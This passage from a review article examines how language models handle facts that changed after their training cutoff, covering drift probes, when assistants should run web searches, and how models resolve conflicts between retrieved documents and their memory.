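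They also gave identical questions to two models with different cutoffs, choosing facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5 per cent of cases, which they take as evidence that the score reflects the information stored in each model. But each probe may instead have learned its own model's cutoff. Because the probes were trained on labels for different cutoffs, one could give high scores to questions about 2024 and the other low scores, even if neither model contained any information about the particular fact. Comparing scores on facts that did not change between the cutoffs would help distinguish the two explanations.

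The researchers suggest that possible officeholders compete as a model retrieves an answer, and that this competition leaves a trace in the model that it doesn't use to produce the answer. To test this, they computed a direction that separates outdated answers from correct ones and removed it from the hidden states. None of 300 Llama 2 answers changed. However, that direction is almost unrelated to the one the probe uses, so the experiment doesn't show what the drift signal does.

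### Checking a fifth of the answers

An assistant could use a drift score to decide which answers to check first. To simulate this, Elbadry and colleagues ranked the test questions by a score, looked up the top 20 per cent in Wikidata and kept the model's own answers for the rest.

| Score used for ranking | Share of stale facts found |
|---|---|
| Random order | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe for correctness | 29% |
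| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Constant-rate formula | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The effect on accuracy is smaller. After the lookups, 76.5 per cent of all answers were right with the probe, 73.0 per cent with first-token entropy and 71.7 per cent with random checks. Entropy needed a lookup budget of 29 per cent to match the probe at 20 per cent. For facts with no earlier change on record, which the formula cannot rank, the probe's lead over entropy shrank to four points. The simulation assumes that every lookup returns the right answer, but web searches do not always do so.

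The 45 per cent for first-token entropy is surprisingly high for a measure that was near chance on post-cutoff questions. A second simulation, on four of the models, counted only wrong answers that named someone who had held the post. The drift probe found 66 per cent of these errors, and the best of nine confidence-based methods found 34 per cent.

The probe also works on other kinds of fact, though less accurately. The researchers extended the data to 18 relations, including media posts and corporate ownership. When they trained on 17 and tested on the one left out, the average AUROC was 0.82. A high drift score doesn't show what the new answer is. The researchers have not tried models above 9 billion parameters, and their newest cutoff is June 2024, two years behind the leading assistants. The probe also needs a model's hidden states, which outsiders can't access in closed models such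 as Claude.

### When the older fact outscores the newer one

A model sometimes gives an outdated answer even though it has learned the newer fact. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of state and chief executive. They tested four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new names, averaging per token to avoid penalizing long names. They made this comparison for a plain question about who holds the post, then for the same question with "As of" and a date within the new holder's term.

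A case counts as a conflict if the old name scores higher without the date and the new name scores higher with it. The new name must also reach an average log-probability of at least −3 per token in the dated version, or about 5 per cent for a typical token, which is a lenient test of whether the model knows the name. Among the records that passed, the share of conflicts ranged from 4.1 per cent in the smallest model to 10.3 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

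Across all the records, every model gave the old name a higher probability than the new one on 53 to 54 per cent of plain questions. For Llama, only about one in eight of those cases met the definition of a conflict. In the rest, the new name was too improbable even with the date, or adding the date did not make it more probable than the old name. On these data, models prefer outdated answers more often because their knowledge of the newer fact is missing or weak than because they know it but rank it below the older one.

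For the conflict cases, a short prefix such as "In 2023:" put the new name ahead 61 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 42 per cent for an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact. The prefix did well partly because Hossain and colleagues had selected these cases for responding to a date. The year also has to fall within the new holder's term, and an assistant can't work out which year to use without information about who took over. When the models wrote freely, no method reliably produced the new name, and the models often continued with a definition or other text instead of a name.

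These conflicts are hard to find in advance. A probe trained to detect them had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66 on new subjects. The affected facts also differed between models. Of 1,287 records that showed a conflict in at least one model, only six showed one in all four. A fixed list of risky questions would therefore be of little use.

A model may give an outdated answer because more of its training text repeats the older fact. Hossain and colleagues propose this explanation but test it only indirectly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, describes a similar pattern in medicine, where models often gave outdated verdicts because their training text was full of older literature.

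Larger models show a related gap between choosing an answer and writing one. For *When Facts Change: Probing LLMs on Evolving Knowledge with evolveQA*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built questions from AWS and Azure cloud service announcements and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. They set the correct answer separately for each of 12 models, using only documents from before that model's cutoff. The models got 53 to 76 per cent right in multiple choice, but 12 to 51 per cent when they had to write the answer. When a model's written answer was out of date, the model picked the current answer in multiple choice in 32 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the source of the questions.

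Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models hold the newer facts but fail to recall them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time, and multiple choice also helps with facts that never changed. On the AWS questions, having options raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 36 points for both changing and stable facts. On the Azure questions, it raised the score by 47 points for changing facts and 28 for stable ones, which does suggest that facts that have changed are harder to recall.

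Adding the current date to the prompt generally did not help the models in this study. This need not conflict with the result for date prefixes, because the tests were different. Hossain and colleagues chose a date when the new fact was true and compared two given names. The evolveQA models had only today's date and had to produce the answer themselves, which is closer to an assistant's position.

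Newer models still have trouble choosing between versions of a fact. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on customs rules in Bangladesh, where an old duty rate remains the right answer for the period it covered. The researchers chose models whose training data extended past the newest rule. The best average score was 68.5 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on questions that gave the date only indirectly, for example as three years after another date.

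## Deciding whether to search

Eighteen months after the cutoff, the stored name of the club's coach has about a 45 per cent chance of being right. A search is worth making when

(accuracy after search − accuracy from memory) × value of a right answer > cost of searching

A search involves a fee, the computing needed to read the pages, and a wait for the user. The value of giving a right answer instead of a wrong one includes avoiding any harm the wrong answer would do. Suppose that value is 10, and the fee, computing and wait add up to 0.5 in the same unit.

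| Question | From memory | After search | Gain in value | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who coaches the club? | 45% | 85% | 4.0 | +3.5 |
| Where was Juan Soto born? | 98% | 97% | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Searching makes the birthplace answer slightly worse in this example, because the model almost always answers correctly from memory, and a retrieved page can be wrong or describe someone else with the same name.

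At these values, a search is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than 0.5/10, or 5 percentage points. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) gives the actual fee as $10 per 1,000 searches for both OpenAI and Anthropic, or one cent each. A 5-point gain covers that fee if a right answer is worth at least 20 cents, but the fee doesn't account for the delay or the extra text the model has to read.

The rule also implies a date from which to start searching. Accuracy from memory is about c × exp(−rt). If confidence at the cutoff is 95 per cent and accuracy after a search is 85 per cent, searching is worthwhile once 0.95 × exp(−rt) drops below 0.80, which happens when rt reaches 0.17. That is about four months after the cutoff for the club, and about ten months for an office that changes hands every five years.

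*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks the decision into need, utility and affordability. A model needs help with a question if its answer from memory falls below an acceptable standard. The utility of a search is the change it makes to the score, which can be negative. If a budget allows only K searches, they should go to the K questions with the largest positive gains. Utility cannot exceed the room for improvement, so on a question that a model gets right 98 per cent of the time, even a perfect search engine adds only 2 points. If a search is worth making only when it adds more than 5 points, an assistant can skip it whenever its answer is at least 95 per cent likely to be right, without estimating how good the search would be.

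### What can trigger a search

An assistant has to estimate these accuracies before it searches. Researchers have tried several signals, and most of the early ones were not designed for facts that change.

Mallen and colleagues (2023) decided whether to search based on a subject's popularity, measured by its Wikipedia page views. They set a threshold for each type of question and searched only for subjects below it, because models remember famous subjects better and retrieved text sometimes misled them about facts they knew. But popularity is a poor guide to whether a fact is current, so this rule would skip some of the searches that matter most.

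FLARE (2023) checks the model's confidence as it writes. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token's probability falls below a threshold, the software searches with a query based on the draft. The model then rewrites the sentence with the search results in its input. An outdated name that the model gives confidently would pass this check.

The confidence a model states in words can also match its accuracy less closely when search is on. Kale tested this on 783 questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs. With search on, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 points to 17 for GPT-5 and from 10 to 27 for GPT-5-mini. A confidence threshold set with search off may therefore be wrong for the same model once it has a search tool.

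In Self-RAG (2024), the model requests searches itself. It is trained on text that contains special markers, and it learns to generate them along with ordinary words. One marker means that retrieval is needed, and the software searches when the model generates that marker or gives it a high enough probability. Other markers grade the retrieved passages. Another language model added the markers to the training text, so how well Self-RAG detects that a changing fact needs a search is limited by how accurately that model placed them.

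Adaptive-RAG (2024) uses a separate, smaller model to choose between no retrieval, one retrieval and several rounds. This classifier is trained mainly on the simplest route that produced a right answer to each question. Because it predicts how complex a question is, it may skip retrieval for "Who coaches the club?", which is a simple question with an answer that changes. A classifier trained to predict how soon answers change would suit such questions better, but the best model in Piryani and colleagues' tests predicted this correctly only about half the time.

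Reinforcement learning can build the search rule into the model. The model attempts many questions and may search any number of times, a grader scores the results, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each search loses 0.05, the same ratio as in the example above. For the coach, searching earns 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 on average and answering from memory earns 0.45. For the birthplace, searching earns 0.92 and answering from memory earns 0.98. A model that maximises this reward will search for the coach and answer from memory for the birthplace.

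If training doesn't penalize searches, the model has little reason to stop searching. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) note in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that rewards based only on the final answer encourage longer reasoning and often make models inefficient. Even with a penalty, if the answer key dates from before the model's cutoff, training will reward answering from memory more than its later accuracy justifies.

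A newer approach uses the model's hidden states to decide when to search. The drift probe also reads hidden states, so it could serve the same purpose. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the hidden states of six open models to predict which questions each model needed help with. They then ran a web-search test that allowed searches on at most 40 per cent of questions. Gemma 3 scored 0.67 when it chose which questions to search and 0.71 when the classifier chose, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 either way. The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because it ranked all the questions before any searches were assigned, while the models' own searches were counted in the order they came until the limit was reached.

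Classifiers that predicted utility were less reliable. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it.

### Needless searches

Wu and colleagues tested how far models are from making the best choices about whether to search. They had seven models describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs. Each model answered without search, with compulsory search, and with optional search. They also worked out the best possible choices in hindsight by keeping whichever of the first two answers scored higher. The table gives factuality scores from 0 to 1 for four of the models, with the share of questions searched in brackets.

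| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and gained nothing on average, although nearly the same number of searches on better-chosen questions would have added 9 points. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, regardless of the question.

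The hindsight figures overstate what a real trigger could achieve. A model's score on a question varies somewhat by chance, and always keeping the better of two scores turns that variation into an apparent gain. Chance may also exaggerate the harm from searching. When GPT-OSS-120B already had a high score from memory, a compulsory search lowered it in 32 per cent of cases, but a score near the top of the scale can move little except down. When its score from memory was low or middling, searching raised it in 44 per cent of cases.

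Xie and colleagues looked at questions that no search can answer, such as who will be president of the United States in 2075. Their 1,188 questions are half answerable and half not. To measure efficiency, they divide the total cost of all the answers by the number of correct responses, and count declining an unanswerable question as correct. The cost of one answer, in tokens, is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

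Across nine models, a search tool raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent. On the unanswerable ones, the share of correct refusals dropped from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. The number of tokens used per correct response doubled, from 382 to 765. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy levelled off at about seven, but the number of tokens used per correct response kept rising.

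Telling six of the models that declining was acceptable helped somewhat. It raised correct refusals by 10 points and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

These questions depend very little on recent facts. When Xie and colleagues replaced the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, average accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 71.4 to 71.1 per cent. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of wasted searches but a poor measure of what an assistant loses by failing to search for a fact that has changed.

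### News questions and textbook questions

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial assistants for both errors using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are about facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as the researchers know. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half are textbook questions, such as which agreement regulates trade in conventional arms. Every question includes the option "not enough information".

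They summarise the results in two scores, each running from −1 to 1:

- *The Net Awareness Score* covers the news questions. A model gains a point for searching and then answering correctly, and loses one for not searching. It scores zero if the search fails, or if it answers correctly without searching and gives a sound reason.
- *The Knowledge Integrity Score* covers the textbook questions. A model gains a point for a correct answer with a sound reason and no search, and loses one for searching or declining. Anything else scores zero.

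The researchers then divide each total by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini, for example, searched and answered correctly on 77 per cent of the news questions and did neither on 3 per cent. Those figures would give an awareness score of 0.74, but another language model judged some of GPT-5 mini's reasons unsound, which lowered the score to 0.72.

| Product | News questions searched | Textbook questions searched | Awareness | Integrity |
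|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only 2 of the 200 textbook questions. Mistral Small rarely searched, although it answered 38 of the 39 news questions correctly when it did. On 47 per cent of the news questions, it chose "not enough information" without searching, which would have been sensible if it had had no search tool.

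Much of this selectivity depends on wording. Of the news questions, 117 contain a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the textbook questions. GPT-5 mini searched on 98 per cent of the news questions with a cue and 82 per cent of those without. Without a cue, Grok's rate fell from 99 to 77 per cent and Mistral's from 34 to 2. The awareness scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok on the questions without a cue were 0.58 and 0.57, down from 0.83 and 0.85. People often leave out such cues when they ask who coaches a club.

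The comparison between products is shaky. The researchers meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts it did not know, but GPT-5 mini never received that instruction. Grok's prompt contained a stray sentence about invoices. The results for the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are unusable or doubtful because of faults in the test software. Each model answered each question once, and all five are older or smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026. The answer key is wrong for some news questions, and some refer to an article that the model cannot see. Others are easy to guess. Without search, models were right on 69 to 79 per cent of the news questions they attempted, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

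The benchmark also lacks the hardest case for changing facts, a question to which the model has a familiar answer that has since become wrong. A model has no old answer to the question about the metal, so the gap in its knowledge is fairly obvious, and the textbook answers are still right.

### Searching for facts that have changed

Kale tested that missing case in August 2026 with 288 questions about roles, offices and similar facts that had changed since the models' cutoffs. Each question was about the present, and the models could search up to twice to answer it.

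| Model | Searched | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% |

No model got any question right without searching, but most errors came after a search. GPT-5 got about 82 questions wrong and had failed to search on 23 of them, so roughly 59 of its errors came from poor queries, poor pages or misread results. When it searched, it was right about 77 per cent of the time, so the 85 per cent in the coach example is somewhat optimistic for a product like this.

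Kale's questions about older facts show why a fact that predates the cutoff may still be worth a search. GPT-5-mini answered 52 per cent of them correctly with search off and 85 per cent with search on. It chose to search on 607 of the 783 questions. On those, searching corrected 246 wrong answers and spoiled 26 right ones. (The equivalent counts for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 do not fit their overall accuracy in the same study, so the GPT-5-mini figures are safer.)

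Accuracy on these older facts was lowest when the models searched twice. Kale takes the lower accuracy after searching as a sign that needless searches can do harm, but the models probably searched more on harder questions. The 246 corrections and 26 spoiled answers are better evidence because they come from comparing answers to the same questions.

### The same 1,000 prompts, 140 searches or 825

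Models from different companies search at very different rates. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, all opening messages from real users' ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT had originally searched the web to answer half of them. In the new test, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web to answer 140, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 825.

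The researchers then switched search off and repeated the prompts for which each model had searched. A language model graded both sets of answers from 1 to 5 on factuality, completeness and relevance.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality, without → with search | Completeness, without → with search | Relevance, without → with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 → 3.50 | 2.56 → 3.52 | 3.26 → 4.06 |
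| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 → 3.13 | 2.91 → 3.50 | 3.48 → 3.74 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 → 3.81 | 3.57 → 4.13 | 4.18 → 4.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 → 3.29 | 3.30 → 3.47 | 3.85 → 3.72 |

Claude searched the most, with 825 searches, and gained the least. Its answers became slightly more complete but less factual and less relevant, so under the search rule many of those searches were probably not worth making. Grok searched nearly as often and improved on all three measures, so frequent searching isn't always wasteful. Grok's factuality score rose by 0.51 points over 766 prompts, while GPT-5.3-chat's rose by 0.69 over only 140.

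GPT-5.3-chat may have searched too little. Its answers to the other 860 prompts scored higher, at 3.97 for factuality. Amani and colleagues conclude from similar results in all four models that the models are good at recognizing when a search is unnecessary, but the data don't establish this. Those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers never made the models search for them, so nobody knows how much a search would have improved the answers.

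The small differences for Claude also depend on an imprecise grader. The grader rated factuality on a five-point scale, and on 30 sample answers it came within one point of the typical human grade 67 per cent of the time.

System prompts explain part of the difference in search rates. To separate their effect from the models' own effect, the researchers took the search instructions from leaked system prompts for three OpenAI models and gave each model all three sets.

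| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

On the 1,000 prompts, o4-mini searched a quarter less often when given GPT-5.3-chat's more conservative instructions, but still more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat did. A developer can adjust a model's search rate with instructions, but training appears to matter more.

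### What developers tell their models about searching

Companies keep most of their search instructions private. Anthropic publishes a system prompt for each Claude model, but its *System prompts* page says the published version applies to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used when search is on.

The published prompts still contain some advice about searching. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks changes to these prompts, quotes an instruction for Claude to use a tool such as search to find missing information before asking the user. This instruction is unlikely to trigger a search when the model's answer is outdated, because the model already has an answer and doesn't register any information as missing.

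A passage in the Opus 5 prompt, which Willison (2026) also quotes, is closer to the search rule, but it covers only one event, a suspension of access to two Claude models in June 2026. It includes a caution that things may have changed since and an instruction for Claude to check "for newer information when it can search".

According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the prompt for Fable 5.1 includes the model's reliable cutoff and the current date, which the model needs to calculate how old its knowledge is. The prompt tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone in the present. For Anthropic's own products, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) warns that "details may have changed" and has Claude send users to the company's website, which is a reasonable substitute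 for searching when search is off.

OpenAI's *Web search* advises developers to use the search tool when an agent "needs to look up information", but doesn't explain how to recognise that need. Elsewhere, OpenAI's documentation distinguishes models without step-by-step reasoning, which simply pass the user's query to the search tool, from reasoning models, which manage the search themselves.

Software outside the model may also decide whether to search. *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, argues from user reports and a leaked prompt that Google's software decides for each question whether Gemini gets its search tool. In one user's test, Gemini searched for the weather when asked in English but not in Finnish. Google has not confirmed that its software works this way.

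The passages from Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention the value of a right answer. Under the rule, an assistant should search at a much lower risk of error for a user who needs a visa fee to make a payment than for someone settling a pub argument. The passages also don't distinguish facts by how fast they change. The instruction that Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote for their experiment has a similar weakness. It allows searches for obscure facts "you do not know", but a coach's name that the model has memorized doesn't appear to be one of those, even if it is outdated.

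### The case for always searching

If models are bad at deciding when to search and searches cost a cent, an assistant could search for every factual question. In Wu and colleagues' test on entities, all seven models scored at least as high when they had to search every time as when they chose for themselves, before counting the cost. Kale's results also favour searching every time for facts that have changed. GPT-5 was 90.9 per cent accurate when Kale's own software ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results, compared with 71.4 per cent when GPT-5 used its built-in search tool. Part of that gain may come from the different search engine.

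The case for searching is strongest for small models, which store fewer facts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that small models also searched less often than large ones and often made up answers instead. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on successful answers from the 32-billion-parameter version. With this ordinary training, the small model scored 47.9 out of 100 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. When the researchers kept only examples in which the larger model had looked up its information instead of relying on memory, the score rose to 57.6. The larger model scored 60.3.

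They then tested whether the small model could safely skip some searches. A probe estimated each model's confidence on every search query, and the model answered the queries with the highest estimates from memory.

| Share of queries answered from memory | Drop in score, 32B model | Drop in score, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | less than 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 |

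The large model could skip a tenth of its searches with almost no loss in performance, but the small one did worse when it skipped even a twentieth. This fits the search rule, since few searches would gain less than the threshold for a model with poor memory. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy assumes the retrieved text is accurate. Their questions also concern mostly settled facts, so the large model may not be able to skip as many searches when facts change.

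For a model with a good memory, the choice between always searching and using a trigger depends on what people ask and how often the trigger misses. Suppose that of 100 questions, 20 are like the coach and 80 are like the birthplace, with the same values as before. Always searching gains 20 × 3.5 = 70 on the coach questions and loses 80 × 0.6 = 48 on the birthplace questions, for a net gain of 22. A perfect trigger would search only on the coach questions and gain 70. A trigger that never searches on birthplace questions but misses some coach questions still does better than always searching, unless it misses more than about 69 per cent of them.

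The result changes considerably if the penalty for each search is lowered to 0.1. Searching for everything then gains 62 and a perfect trigger gains 78, so a selective assistant does worse than one that always searches if it misses more than 21 per cent of the coaches. On Kale's changed facts, models missed 6 to 12 per cent of the searches they needed. On Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions without a time cue, GPT-5 mini missed 18 per cent and Grok 4 Fast missed 23 per cent.

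## What models do when a document contradicts their memory

A search corrects an outdated answer only if the model drops that answer when a page contradicts it. Early experiments gave different estimates of how often models do this. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their stored answer about 47 per cent of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed a contradicting document about 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to how the researchers made their documents.

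### Clues left in the document

Longpre's group used entity substitution, which takes a real passage and replaces the right answer with another name. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the question is who meets people at the gates of heaven. The passage describes golden gates in the clouds and the keeper of the "keys to the kingdom", but it names the keeper as Mary Quant, a British fashion designer. The rest of the passage still points to Saint Peter, so a model that answers "Saint Peter" may be using the passage rather than ignoring it.

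Xie's group had a language model write a new passage supporting the false answer. One such passage says that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the French government's website lists it as the capital, and that the royal palace is there. The claim is absurd, but no detail in the passage conflicts with it.

A later experiment supports this explanation. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on false statements about capital cities and similar facts. Replacing a one-sentence claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Length alone can have a similar effect in some models. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent in one model from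 Pythia, an older open family, but lowered it in several newer models.

The quality of the writing only partly explains how often models keep their stored answers. According to Kortukov and colleagues, Si and colleagues (2023) also used entity substitution, but their GPT-3 models kept the stored answer less often than Longpre's models had. Longpre's models kept it at most 20 per cent of the time on one set of questions and as much as 75 per cent on another. The number of documents also matters. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages at once, their models gave a memorised answer less than 3.6 per cent of the time.

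### Real documents and wrong memories

Longpre's and Xie's groups both gave models false documents that contradicted correct memories. When a fact has changed, a retrieved document is more often correct and the model's memory wrong, and Kortukov and colleagues tested that case. They took six question sets that come with real passages and kept the questions that a model got wrong without the passage. For example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the answer in the passage was cholera.

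Three open models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, repeated their wrong answer in 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases when a document contradicted it, depending on the model and the questions. Mixtral switched to the right answer in 77 per cent of cases on average. In most of the rest it gave a new wrong answer, so misreading the passage was a bigger problem than repeating the original answer. The count of repeated answers is slightly low because it includes only exact repetitions.

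These figures may be too optimistic for facts that have changed. Many of the wrong answers were probably guesses, which models give up easily, but a model can be highly confident in an outdated answer, such as the name of a team's former coach. The models were also more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared in the passage. This is common with changing facts, since news of a new coach usually names the old one.

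Augenstein reports that synthetic datasets exaggerate how often models reject documents that contradict their memory, and that such conflicts are rare in text that real searches return.

### One document, an earlier answer or an instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that experiments on conflict have mixed up three situations, each with its own main influence on the result:

- *One document alone.* The model sees a document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
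- *Memory and document both in play.* The model has already given its own answer when the document arrives. How well it knows the fact matters most.
- *A task that names the source.* The prompt tells the model to use the document or its own knowledge. The instruction matters most.

To test this account, he made 9,970 calls to five models. He used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, in three equal groups based on how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model first answered without a document, then saw one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, in each of the situations. He tested the instructions that named a source on a separate sample of 100 questions.

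| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The table shows the share of answers that followed the false sentence. Changing the instructions had by far the largest effect, taking Claude from always repeating the same false sentence to almost never repeating it.

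Answering from memory first had a smaller effect, which depended on how famous the subject was. Claude then followed the false sentence for 95 per cent of the obscure subjects and 72 per cent of the famous ones, while Gemini's rate hardly varied. This could be a problem for changing facts, because Claude might be most likely to keep an outdated answer when the subject is famous, such as the former coach of a well-known club. This is a guess, since the questions were about stable facts.

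The earlier answer may not be the only cause of the fall from 99.1 to 85.1 per cent. The prompt in that condition also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which could have made the model more careful. When the prompt included only a reminder of Claude's answer, without a separate conversation turn or the statement about disagreement, Claude followed the sentence 94.2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's drop is also partly due to hedging, since it gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases.

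The account doesn't directly explain the gap between Longpre's and Xie's results, because both studies used one document alone. It relies on the difference in document quality to explain that gap, but the experiment did not vary quality. Its best-supported claim is that researchers should not compare results from prompts with different instructions.

### When the task decides which source is right

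Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested instructions with longer and more persuasive documents. For each model, they found answers that it gave consistently however they worded the question. They then gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model said that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to an alien dance party.

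When asked to answer from memory and ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7 per cent with a plausible one. When asked to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. The model therefore relied on each source in tasks that required ignoring it. Conflict made little difference on a task that only required copying a sentence.

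GPT-5.5 ignored the document much more reliably in Jeripity Venkata's test than GPT-5.2 did in its own, but GPT-5.5 got only a single bare sentence and a warning that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.2 got full passages about questions with more than one defensible answer. An instruction to rely on memory probably works less well when the document is convincing.

Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage several times could pull models towards it as strongly as adding an explanation of why it disagreed with the usual answer. When models still made errors, they favoured whichever answer appeared more often. Several websites that copy one mistaken report could have the same effect in a search.

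Conflicts can also distort the grading in such experiments. As a grader, GPT-4o marked an answer about toothache wrong even though the answer faithfully reported a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. A grader with an old training cutoff could make a similar mistake about a new officeholder if it relied on its memory instead of the answer key.

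### Facts that changed in 2025

None of these experiments compares changed facts with stable ones. Wallat and colleagues built the WikiRecentChanges dataset to make that comparison. They took 2,380 Wikidata facts dated 2025, such as a player's new team or a newly elected official, and a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces and native languages. For each fact, a language model wrote a true paragraph based on Wikipedia and a false one in the same style, each three or four sentences long.

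This gives four combinations, which the case of Juan Soto illustrates:

| | True document | False document |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact: his team | New York Mets | Chicago White Sox |
| Stable fact: his birthplace | Santo Domingo | Havana |

A model that considered mutability would accept the Mets, because players change teams, and reject Havana, because birthplaces don't change. It couldn't use mutability to reject the White Sox. The prompt told models to evaluate the document critically and not to use it merely because it was there.

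The next table shows how often each model's answer matched the document. It leaves out results for true documents about stable facts, which models followed 86 to 94 per cent of the time.

| Model | False, stable fact | True, changed fact | False, changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 95.1% | 83.0% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 94.0% | 83.2% | 88.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 91.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
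| Qwen3 8B | 87.2% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2% | 77.9% | 84.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4% | 68.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 51.5% | 44.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 63.7% | 60.6% |

Seven of the eight models accepted false claims about stable facts more often than true reports of a change. The eighth, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted the true reports more often, but by only 6 points.

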